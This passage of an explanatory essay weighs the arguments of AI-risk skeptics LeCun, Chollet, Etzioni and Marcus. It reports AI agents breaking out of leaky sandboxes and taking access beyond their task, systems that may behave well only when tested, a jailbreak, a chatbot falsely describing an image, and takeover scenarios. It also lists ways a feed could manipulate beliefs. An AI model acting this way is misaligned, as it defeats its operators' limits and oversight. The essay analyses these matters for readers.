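LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different things, but the standard reply is that a system could seek power without any drive to dominate, because power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a shipping company tells a very capable AI agent to cut fuel costs. The agent could save more fuel if it controlled more ships and had more computing power, and it can't save any if someone switches it off. It can work this out from the goal it already has. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

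In September 2026, Hinton said that even without a bad actor, an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not human well-being.

Orangutans are a bad example for LeCun in this respect, because people have cleared much of Borneo's forest to grow palm oil without any wish to dominate the orangutans who lived there.

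But the reply doesn't show that every capable system will seize power. An agent with a small task and a deadline would gain little from controlling a fleet, and might never consider doing so. Most people would find more money and influence useful, yet few try to overthrow a government, because they have scruples and might fail. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect pressure toward seeking power, but how much that pressure matters depends on whether designers can reliably limit what a system will do, and LeCun thinks they can.

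### Guardrails that a system cannot break

LeCun told TIME that engineers could hard-wire objectives so that a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails. His research on world models shows how this might work. A world model is a program that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. In LeCun and Manyika, he describes how a system could use one to plan. A person specifies a target state, and the system searches for a sequence of actions that leads to it.

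In symbols, the model predicts sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where s is a state, a is an action and t counts the steps. The planner looks for actions that bring the final state as close as possible to the target. A guardrail adds a condition that every predicted state must meet. For example, a robot carrying medicine through a hospital might have to stay at least a meter from any person. The planner would reject any route that passed closer to someone than that, even if it served the goal better.

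This is a more serious proposal than telling an AI system to be good. A language model learns which answers people like from their ratings, and it may or may not generalize as they hope. The hospital robot would check each plan against an explicit rule before moving. If the rule covered everything people cared about and the robot's predictions were accurate, it could not act on a dangerous subgoal.

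Both conditions are hard to meet. The robot could keep its distance from everyone and still block a fire exit, because nobody wrote a rule about fire exits. It could also hit a child running out of a room because its world model failed to predict that the child would do so. LeCun says that designing guardrails is like designing laws for people, and that it is easier than others claim. But companies pay lawyers to find profitable loopholes in laws, and legislatures then spend years closing them. This works well enough because lawmakers can keep up. It would work less well against a system that found loopholes faster than anyone could close them.

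Today's leading AI agents don't have this design either. They rely on language models, which LeCun considers a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he offered the weaker assurance that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Yet in LeCun and Manyika he criticizes fine-tuning because it covers common questions but leaves a "long tail" of others, on which a seemingly brilliant model can suddenly look stupid. If so, fine-tuning probably misses some dangerous questions too. The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, according to Techdirt.

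### Jets, gradual progress and jobs

LeCun also expects engineers to have time to correct their mistakes. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested jet and sent it across the Atlantic. Airliners became safe over decades of careful engineering, and he thinks AI will too. In Seoul he called AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He argued that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over people, because AI improves gradually in many fields. He thought developing AI would be safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

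TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind modern air safety killed thousands of passengers. After those crashes, engineers were still alive to study the wreckage. LeCun's comparison with aviation is reassuring about accidents that people can notice and survive, but less so about a system that behaves well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. Developers could then mistake a hidden fault for a solved one. Gradual progress helps only if early failures are visible and companies respond to them.

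In 2023 LeCun answered that last worry by telling the BBC that if you find a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it" (TechSpot). A cautious laboratory could follow this rule, but doing so is harder when it expects a competitor to build the system anyway. Partly for this reason, some AI executives have called for governments to slow everyone down together, which LeCun opposes.

His comparison with earlier machines also explains why he rejects warnings about jobs. He told the BBC in 2023 that AI would not put many people out of work permanently, though it would change what work they did. In May 2026 he called predictions of mass job loss "extremely destructive" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). He said AI is "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient". He advised people to listen to economists instead of chief executives,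 who have an interest in making their products sound powerful. He was especially concerned about high school students who had become depressed after reading that AI would take their jobs and then kill everyone.

Angelo found some support for LeCun in unemployment figures. The rate among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2 percent in September 2025 to 6.4 percent the following March. That is evidence against a collapse in entry-level work so far, but six months is a short time in which to judge a technology that is still improving. Angelo found no research on how the warnings affect teenagers. LeCun accepts fewer present harms than Ng did in 2023.

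### Misuse as a contest

LeCun accepts that some people will use AI for bad purposes, as some used the printing press and the internet to spread lies. He told TIME in 2023 that society might want to live with those risks because the benefits are so large. He said that open models had been available for several years without any massive wave of disinformation, cyberattacks or lethal pathogens, and he compared such fears to the plots of "James Bond villain" films.

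He also expects better AI to beat bad uses of AI. His favorite example is Facebook. He said its software automatically took down 95 percent of hate speech by 2022, compared with about 25 percent automatically detected five years earlier, and he credited the improvement entirely to better language models. If the 95 percent is Facebook's published rate, it is the share of removed posts that software found before a user reported them. That rate leaves out hate speech that nobody removed, so it doesn't show how much of all hate speech the software caught. Even so, software that could read many more languages was a real gain for the defenders.

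At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun applied similar reasoning to security, saying that email brought spam and scams and people fixed those too. Filters did make email usable, though scams remain common. Filtering spam is easier in some respects than protecting a hospital's computers. An email provider sees all its users' incoming mail, can update its filter for everyone overnight, and does little harm if it lets one message in a hundred through. A hospital may run software that nobody has updated in years, and an attacker needs only one way in.

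When commenting on actual AI-enabled attacks, LeCun has said more about the motives of those raising the alarm than about defense. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign. When a US senator reacted with alarm, LeCun told him on X that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun may have been right to distrust a company's account of its own product, but his reply didn't explain how the targets of such a campaign would protect themselves.

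Anthropic's Mythos model made the question more pressing in April 2026. Anthropic found that Mythos could identify and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) treats this as both good and bad news, since the same skill helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Hulick's *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?* (2026) describes a contest between attackers and defenders that new models are speeding up.

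This fits LeCun's picture of a contest better than it fits his remedy. Anthropic first limited Mythos to a group of organizations that could use it to patch their systems, which gave them a head start. If the company had published the model's parameters, attackers would have received the model on the same day as defenders. LeCun could answer that the chosen organizations were few and that a bank in Nairobi needs protection as much as one in New York. That is a good argument for giving more defenders access, but a company can do so without publishing the model.

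### Leaky sandboxes

LeCun gave his fullest response to AI agents that exceed their limits in an interview published on October 1, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He had "zero concerns" about a string of incidents that included the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he called them "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he said. He said the companies were supposed to keep the agents in sandboxes, closed environments for testing software, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

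LeCun was conceding a good deal, since on his account some of the world's richest AI companies could not contain their own software. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had named weak cybersecurity that same week as a main reason AI might do great harm. LeCun drew the opposite lesson because he treats a bad sandbox as the whole explanation.

A person can believe both that a sandbox was badly built and that the agents inside it were misaligned. Suppose a builder tells a contractor to win a bid, and the contractor climbs through a rival's open window to read its offer. The rival should have locked the window, and the contractor was trying to win the bid, as he'd been asked to do. But the builder should still worry about the contractor, because he now knows what the contractor will do when he finds a window open.

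Much of the disagreement is about the word "asked". LeCun means that the agents pursued the task they were given and had no secret ambition. People who worry about misalignment mean that an agent should also respect the limits its operators intended, including any they didn't write down. An agent that completes its task by breaking into another company's computers can do what it was asked in LeCun's sense but not in theirs. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behavior, in which a system acquires access because it helps with its goal, without needing malice or a desire for freedom.

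LeCun's view still has practical merit. Engineers know how to build better sandboxes, but nobody knows how to guarantee what goals a language model will have. The incidents were limited and people learned from them, as he would expect if AI develops like aviation. He can also argue, consistently with his work on guardrails, that the incidents show what is wrong with agents built from language models. But a company can't keep a useful agent in a sandbox forever, because customers want it to send email, spend money and change software. The company eventually has to rely on how the agent behaves outside the sandbox.

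LeCun's explanations of his opponents are also hard to reconcile. In May he said that chief executives had a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. In October he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and he called Amodei "deluded", which suggests that Amodei believes what he says. In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating to seize control, though a person can be both sincere and self-interested. LeCun has interests of his own. He told TIME in 2023 that working at Meta colored his opinions "to some extent", and his new company is betting that language models are the wrong path.

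LeCun's explanation of the incidents can at least be checked. If the sandboxes were the whole problem, agents should stop exceeding their limits once companies build competent sandboxes and state the rules clearly. Better sandboxes will not have been enough if more capable agents keep getting around sound defenses or breaking rules they were clearly given.

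## François Chollet and Oren Etzioni: manipulation and disinformation

Before LeCun raised his worry about AI systems that choose what people read, François Chollet warned in March 2018 that social media algorithms could come to control political beliefs. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks. He urged AI researchers to stop helping Facebook. Four months before the warning, he had attacked one of the main arguments for fearing superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also rejected that fear, but in 2024 he founded a nonprofit and built a tool to detect faked political images and recordings.

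### The case against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass people. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that the idea of an explosion overlooks this. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it is built to work with hands. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

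Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that the real world contains patterns, so a method doesn't need to work on every conceivable problem. His example was Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip lands heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds.

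The rule can't beat guessing on a fair coin, but it can learn any coin's bias. That makes it more general than a rule that always predicts 73 percent heads. A person is more general still, because she would notice if heads and tails alternated. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine could not be more general than a person.

He was right about the theorem, but Chollet had a better argument, which he explained around 2019 in *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He accepted that systems can improve themselves, but argued that when one part gets better, another starts to hold the system back. Science produces better instruments and computers, which speed up science, yet he thought its output had grown only steadily while it consumed exponentially more resources. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to rate the importance of discoveries over the past century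 or more and found no upward trend.

Science may be a poor guide here, because training a researcher takes decades, while a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. That would remove one bottleneck but leave others, such as slow experiments. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Even if Chollet is right about the speed of progress, people could still lose control of AI that improves gradually, especially if they hand over decisions faster than they learn to check them.

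### A feedback loop over human behavior

Chollet wrote a Twitter thread about social media in the week of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, after Facebook admitted that a data firm that assisted Donald Trump's election campaign had improperly obtained information on 50 million of its users. He thought the loss of privacy was the smaller problem. In the thread, which Morlock Elloi (2018) copied to a mailing list in *Please show some conscience*, Chollet argued that a company able both to observe people and to choose what they see can treat their behavior as something to optimize. He expanded on the thread a week later in an essay, *What Worries Me About AI*.

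Suppose the owner of a platform wants people to oppose a new tram line. The platform's software estimates from a user's posts and clicks that she, Priya, mildly favors the line. It predicts how she would react to various posts and shows her one about bakeries that closed during construction. She reads it to the end and leaves a worried comment. The software updates its estimates of her opinion and of what works on people like her, then picks the next post. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Here the reward is a change in Priya's opinion. Each step may have a tiny effect, but the software can repeat it for years on billions of people.

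Chollet compared the mind to software with security flaws that nobody can patch. Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) describes several of the weak points in his essay, and he discussed some of them with Fridman:

- **Identity.** People tie their political beliefs to their sense of who they are, which gives a platform a way to influence both.
- **Approval.** The platform can show a post it likes to people who will agree, or add likes from bots, so that the author holds the view more firmly.
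- **Disapproval.** It can show an unwelcome post to opponents, whose attacks make the author think twice about repeating it.
- **A skewed sample.** A person who mostly sees one opinion will overestimate how many people share it.
- **Personalized arguments.** The platform can find out what changed the minds of people with a similar psychological profile and show her that. Chollet expected that software might eventually write such arguments from scratch.

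None of this requires superintelligence. In the thread, Chollet explained that mass manipulation had not yet happened because "we’re really bad at AI". He said that until 2015, advertisers chose their targets with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. That particular limit is gone now that language models can write a different argument for every reader.

Chollet proposes letting users choose what the algorithm optimizes. He told Fridman that someone on YouTube might set it to maximize how much she learns about a subject instead of how long she watches, and could switch to another algorithm if she felt manipulated. He objected to companies steering people even toward good ends, which he called a totalitarian mindset. He admitted that his own proposal was unlikely to happen.

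Fridman raised a difficulty with Chollet's remedy. He had learned a lot from a documentary about the flat Earth theory, but he thought it might just put other viewers off. Software can't measure learning directly, so it would need a substitute, such as quiz scores or hours of lectures watched. It could raise either without teaching anyone much. The remedy would put the right person in charge of the goal, but engineers would still have to find a way to measure it.

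### How hard it is to change a mind

The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* made the most direct criticism of the thread within a day, arguing that Chollet had confused fooling people with changing their politics. People may easily fall for a fake story, or worry about a true but trivial one, such as the tiny chance that a space station will fall on them, but their politics are part of their identity and much harder to shift. The article added that Americans got their news from many sources and that polarization had grown fastest among the elderly, who used the internet least. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, cited an estimate that one additional advertisement changes the vote of about two people in 10,000.

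That would be 30,000 people in an electorate of 150 million, which could matter in a very close race but is far from mass control. But the estimate is for a single advertisement, whereas Chollet was describing software that tracks each reaction and adjusts its next message over many years. His claim was also partly a forecast, so the weak advertising of 2018 couldn't settle it.

A better test came from experiments that outside researchers ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed for some users. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* summarizes the surveys that followed. Users with altered feeds were no more or less polarized on issues such as immigration than other users. They also knew about as much about the election,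 trusted institutions about as much, and were as likely to vote.

Meta paid the research costs but had no right to approve the findings, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. A more serious problem is that Meta was taking emergency measures to calm its platforms around the election. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that the editors of *Science* later warned that these measures may have affected the conclusions of one of the main papers, which the journal had published.

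The experiments count against the idea that ordinary feeds quickly reshape people's political views. They are weaker evidence about the danger Chollet feared most, because Meta had built its algorithm to hold attention rather than to win people over to a cause. They also covered only one election season, while he was worried about years of exposure.

### Is a news feed misaligned?

In the tram example, an owner wants to change people's minds. But Chollet told Fridman that feeds were already showing "very dangerous dynamics" without anyone intending to manipulate users. Companies had set their algorithms to maximize engagement, meaning clicks, comments and similar reactions. False stories attract more clicks than true ones because their authors can make them as outrageous as they like.

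Stuart Russell uses the same example to argue that misalignment is already here. Engagement is a stand-in for what users value, and a feed that maximizes it can leave them worse off. The hypothetical tutoring program that praises wrong answers has the same fault. Russell adds in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing people as well as by pleasing them. People with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm can gain clicks by making users more extreme, even if nobody at the company wants that. If a simple program can do this, a far more capable one with a poorly chosen goal could do much more harm.

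Fridman put a version of this extension argument to Chollet, suggesting that algorithms steering whole populations could be an existential threat without an intelligence explosion if people lost control of them. Chollet agreed that there were "concerning trends" but declined to predict AI's dangers fifty or a hundred years ahead. Asked how hard it would be to give AI human values, he called this a matter of "objective function engineering" and expected that to become a job title. He therefore accepted much of Russell's premise, that people must choose an AI system's goal with care, but treated that choice as an engineering task.

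In 2018 he had blamed Facebook in particular. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) quotes his reasons, which were that Facebook's product was an opaque feed, that it had run large experiments on users' moods and opinions, and that its leadership was "morally bankrupt". He said that essentially none of this applied to Google, Amazon or Apple. If he was right, people should worry about who runs the algorithm, much as LeCun worries about who owns the AI assistants.

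VentureBeat pointed out that Chollet's own employer, Google, also used AI to choose what people saw. The Verge noted that Google's YouTube routinely recommended extremist videos without malicious intent. This is a problem for Chollet's explanation because a company whose leaders he trusted had produced a similar result.

Facebook's internal documents help separate the two explanations. In 2018 the company changed its feed to make it healthier, but the new version rewarded outrage, according to Hagey and Horwitz in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. That fits Russell's account, since the executives hadn't intended this result. But Hagey and Horwitz also report that Mark Zuckerberg resisted proposed fixes. In a 2020 column, Casey Newton described a slide from a 2018 internal presentation that read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain’s attraction to divisiveness".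 Facebook often set aside the recommendations of employees working on the problem. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel point to a financial motive, since a free service funded by advertising earns its money by capturing attention.

The documents support Russell on how the harm began and Chollet on why it continued. Facebook's managers could change the feed whenever they chose, so the documents do not describe a loss of control. Russell's claim that algorithms make people more extreme has weaker support than his claim about bad stand-ins, because the 2020 experiments found no such change in attitudes. Training a program only to predict the next click does not reward it for reshaping a user over several months. Training that rewarded long-term results would encourage this, which is how the loop in Chollet's thread would work.

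Chollet has since left Google and co-founded the AI company Ndea and the ARC Prize, which tests how well AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles. On his website, he still lists "steerable recommendation engines" among his main interests. While at Google, he told the Mindscape podcast that language models would never be truly intelligent, though other kinds of AI might be. In October 2026, TechRadar reprinted his remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry toward language models (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

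That judgment is hard to sustain now that the companies that bet on language models use them for a growing share of AI research. If it were true, there would be less reason to fear language models but just as much reason to fear whatever replaces them, which Chollet's own company is trying to build.

### A detector for election fakes

Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had been optimistic about AI for almost thirty years before he began to worry about disinformation. The New York Times' *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes* reports that in 2019 he was among the first researchers to warn that a new kind of AI would speed up its spread. By mid-2023 he feared that deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, would swing a major election. He founded TrueMedia.org in January 2024.

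The site combined its own detection software with tools from partner organizations and published its verdicts so that anyone could dispute them. *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert* reports that Etzioni put the site's accuracy above 90 percent but admitted that, like ChatGPT, it could not avoid errors.

The usefulness of that accuracy depends on how many of the submitted clips are fake. Suppose the detector misclassifies 10 percent of fakes and 10 percent of genuine clips. If half of 1,000 clips are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine clips, so nine in ten of its warnings are right. If only 50 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and 95 genuine clips, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. A journalist checking a suspicious recording would be closer to the first case, and a platform scanning everything its users post would be closer to the second.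 In June 2024 Etzioni told listeners that there was no substitute for common sense (Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024)).

TrueMedia.org announced its closure on January 7, 2025, in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). By then it had analyzed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips. Etzioni told GeekWire that the service was expensive to maintain and that becoming a business would not have fitted its charter. With the US election over, it seemed "a natural ending point". Later that month the group published its detectors and the code for its website (*Open source release*, 2025). Georgetown University has since taken over the project (*How TrueMedia Came to Georgetown*).

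The 60,000 files show that people wanted the service, but not how many voters avoided a false belief because of it. Nyhan's objection to Chollet also applies to deepfakes, since a voter can believe a fake recording without changing her vote.

### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni regarded deepfakes as something people do with AI. He rejected the idea of an AI takeover on the grounds that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). A system can be very good at a task and still do nothing until someone asks it to. The distinction is sound, but companies have since built agents that combine intelligence with autonomy, because customers will pay for software that works unattended. Although he doubted a takeover, Etzioni proposed regulating how people use AI, and Brooks (2017), a roboticist who shared his doubts, called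 the proposals "rather sensible".

In 2016 Etzioni wrote an article for MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of a leading AI society when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 responses, a rate of 41 percent. No respondent expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. So three-quarters expected it eventually, and Etzioni didn't ask whether it would be dangerous.

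Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which summarized their complaint as poor survey design and a misleading reading of the results. Dafoe and Russell also found that the answers to Etzioni's survey resembled those of an earlier one co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose evidence Etzioni had meant to refute. Etzioni responded constructively and apologized.

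In a 2020 essay, *How to Know If Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization*, Etzioni made his position easier to test by naming four "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. He wrote that if AI achieved any one of them, people should take it as an early warning that human-level AI was coming. The four have since had different outcomes. Etzioni called his list illustrative, and *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) later proposed a more systematic method, in which groups of experts map how one milestone leads to another.

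In 2020 Amazon's Alexa could not help when Etzioni said that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large", since it couldn't tell which object "it" meant. He said a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would count as a canary, or warning sign. Ordinary chatbots now hold such dialogues every day, so this warning sign has appeared.

One of Etzioni's warning signs that human-level AI is approaching is a car that drives as well as a person, including in unusual situations. That sign has at least nearly appeared. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, but only within areas the company has chosen.

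**AI doctors.** He wanted a system that could interview patients, weigh complications, consult colleagues and come close to a doctor's abilities across many tasks. Chatbots can do parts of this, but hospitals still depend on people for the whole job.

**Framing its own learning problems.** Etzioni illustrated this with a teenager who wants independence, decides to learn to drive, and works on parallel parking after getting the angle wrong. AI agents can now plan experiments, gather data and correct their mistakes, but people usually still supply the goal. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Of the four, this ability matters most for an intelligence explosion and is the hardest to judge.

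Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do, but he gave little reason to think so. The closer a canary is to human-level AI, the better it works as a warning and the less time it leaves. He also assumed that a reliable off-switch would be quick to design, which is doubtful if a capable system has a reason to stop people from using it.

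Etzioni ended the essay with Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars and said Ng was "entirely correct" until the canaries started dying. By that test, Ng's comparison stopped being correct when chatbots learned to hold a conversation. Etzioni does not appear to have publicly revisited his canaries, though he did change his mind about disinformation as the technology improved.

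## Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell: weak systems trusted too much

Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell expect harm from AI systems that fail unpredictably, and that people trust with important work because the answers sound fluent and confident. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. They see AI's weakness as the danger, whereas François Chollet thought in 2018 that it was keeping people safe from mass manipulation for the time being.

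Mitchell gave a harmless example in a public conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. She asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant in it. The picture contained an elephant, but ChatGPT assured her that it didn't. Narayanan and Mitchell say in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* that the chatbot was separate from the program that made the image, so it couldn't see what it was describing. The same mistake would be serious if a clinic asked a chatbot whether a prescription contained a drug that could kill the patient.

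### Mediocre AI

Marcus signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, although he rejected one of the fears behind it. In a blog post quoted in NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), he disagreed with people who thought machines might soon improve themselves beyond human control, and said he was more worried about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists. He separates the risk of AI from the risk of artificial general intelligence, since a program with nothing like human understanding can still write thousands of false news stories overnight.

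Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) reports that misinformation was Marcus's reason for signing. In an interview with CTech (2023), an Israeli technology site, he also warned of fake scientific articles, criminals who use deepfakes to extort money from families, wrong medical advice that kills people, and programs that write insecure code because they don't understand security. The extortion is misuse, but the medical advice and insecure code can cause harm without any ill will if someone trusts the output.

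Marcus did not sign the one-sentence extinction statement that May. He told the news agency AFP that he wasn't that concerned about extinction "because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). Ng made the same complaint. But Marcus described a route to a lesser catastrophe in the same interview, as carried by Briefly. Somebody uses AI to cause chaos in the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates to nuclear war. He said "I don't know" about extinction and gave no percentage for either outcome.

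He also told AFP that companies were building AI systems "that we don't have very good control over". He meant that the systems are hard to control in the way a car with loose steering is, not that they are trying to escape control. The difference matters less once the software can act by itself, because the people it harms may not be able to stop it in either case.

Unlike Ng and LeCun, Marcus wanted strong regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, sitting beside OpenAI's Sam Altman, he called for a national or international agency to govern AI, Terra Daily reports. He had proposed a global nonprofit body in a talk that April, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023). He still held this view in October 2026, when he warned that AI would cost lives and said that neither company self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks would be enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary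 Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

This put Marcus close to Hinton on what to do, even though they disagree about how AI works. Marcus wants AI to use symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules like those in ordinary programs, and he denies that neural networks understand the world. Hinton dislikes symbols and thinks the networks do understand. Yet Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that they shared most of their concerns and were converging on a remedy. Hinton had told Ng he hoped that agreeing on whether AI understands would help researchers agree about risk, but he and Marcus found common ground while still disagreeing on that question.

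Marcus lost some support over the alliance. A reader commenting on his *The Open Letter Controversy*, in which he blamed "corporate irresponsibility" and a lack of regulation, complained that his association with the Future of Life Institute had obscured his nuanced position.

### The objection to Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who largely agrees with the book, quotes much of the review and answers it in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

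Marcus conceded far more than Ng and LeCun have. He wrote that nobody can rule out rogue AI, that nobody has solved the problem of making machines behave in ways compatible with human interests, and that superintelligence might come relatively soon and could be dangerous. He also thought that AI's short-term benefits might not be worth the long-term risks. He summed up his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

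He objected to the certainty in the book's title. As he read it, the argument has three premises: superintelligence is inevitable, it will inevitably seek to eliminate humanity, and nothing can stop it once somebody has built it. He mostly accepted the first and thought the other two much weaker.

Marcus disputed the second premise by pointing out that existing AI systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replied that the book predicts a system that is indifferent, rather than malicious, toward people in the way of its goal. The correction is fair, but it assumes that a superintelligent system built with anything like current methods will in effect maximize its goal. A capable but indifferent system would do far less damage if engineers could build it to stop when a result is good enough.

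Against the third premise, Marcus argued that an AI system might win a conflict with humanity but could also lose, because people would fight back after its first attack. He also accused the book of a statistical error. In its scenarios, AI systems decide to build biological weapons, blackmail everyone in their way, succeed every time and go unnoticed by the authorities. As in Ng's Senate estimate, multiplying the probabilities of such steps gives a very low overall probability. Mowshowitz answered that the AI in the book has backup options and expects many of its moves to fail.

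The chance of a takeover depends heavily on how many attempts an AI gets, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a takeover needs four steps, and each attempt at a step has a 30 percent chance of success. With one attempt at each step, the chance of completing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. With up to five independent attempts at each, the chance of completing a given step rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, and the chance of completing all four to about 48 percent. Marcus can reply that a failed attempt to release a virus would alert people, who would act to prevent four more. The outcome would then depend on how many failures an AI system could hide or survive, which neither the book's story nor this calculation establishes. A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, likewise treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing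 humanity.

Marcus seemed to accept that a superintelligent AI would have a large chance of winning a war with humans, and Mowshowitz also replied, more simply, that this is reason enough not to build one. That answers anyone who defends building it because humans might win, but it is a weaker reply to Marcus's hope for other kinds of AI, with built-in rules such as avoiding harm to humans. Mowshowitz thinks such rules are known to fail, and points out that Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about how they fail.

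### A question for Anderson Cooper's guest

A year later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus at first disagreed mildly. On September 9, 2026, he wrote in *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026) that he disagreed with Coxon "around timing" but found Coxon's account of the leading labs disconcerting and plausible.

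The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) was much harsher, calling the constant focus on extinction a fantasy that had made matters worse. He still defended Coxon against false claims about his career and agreed that the companies were guilty of hubris. He also thought at least some people at them sincerely believed their technology could kill everyone, and found it terrifying that they kept working on it.

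Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or that they will be anytime soon. He doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be eventually. But he asks how machines with both the motive and superintelligence would cause "the complete annihilation of the human species", even if nobody could unplug them. He says he has never seen a sophisticated answer from anyone who fears extinction, and that they know nothing about how war works.

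The question is reasonable when applied to extinction, but it is less useful against loss of control, which requires neither war nor annihilation. If AI systems permanently ran the banks, ports and armies and left every human alive but powerless, Marcus would have been right to reassure Cooper, but humanity would still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks people will probably put AI in charge without any push from the AI. Marcus has more reason than most to take that possibility seriously, because he has complained for years that people trust AI too much.

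### Do the warnings make the labs stronger?

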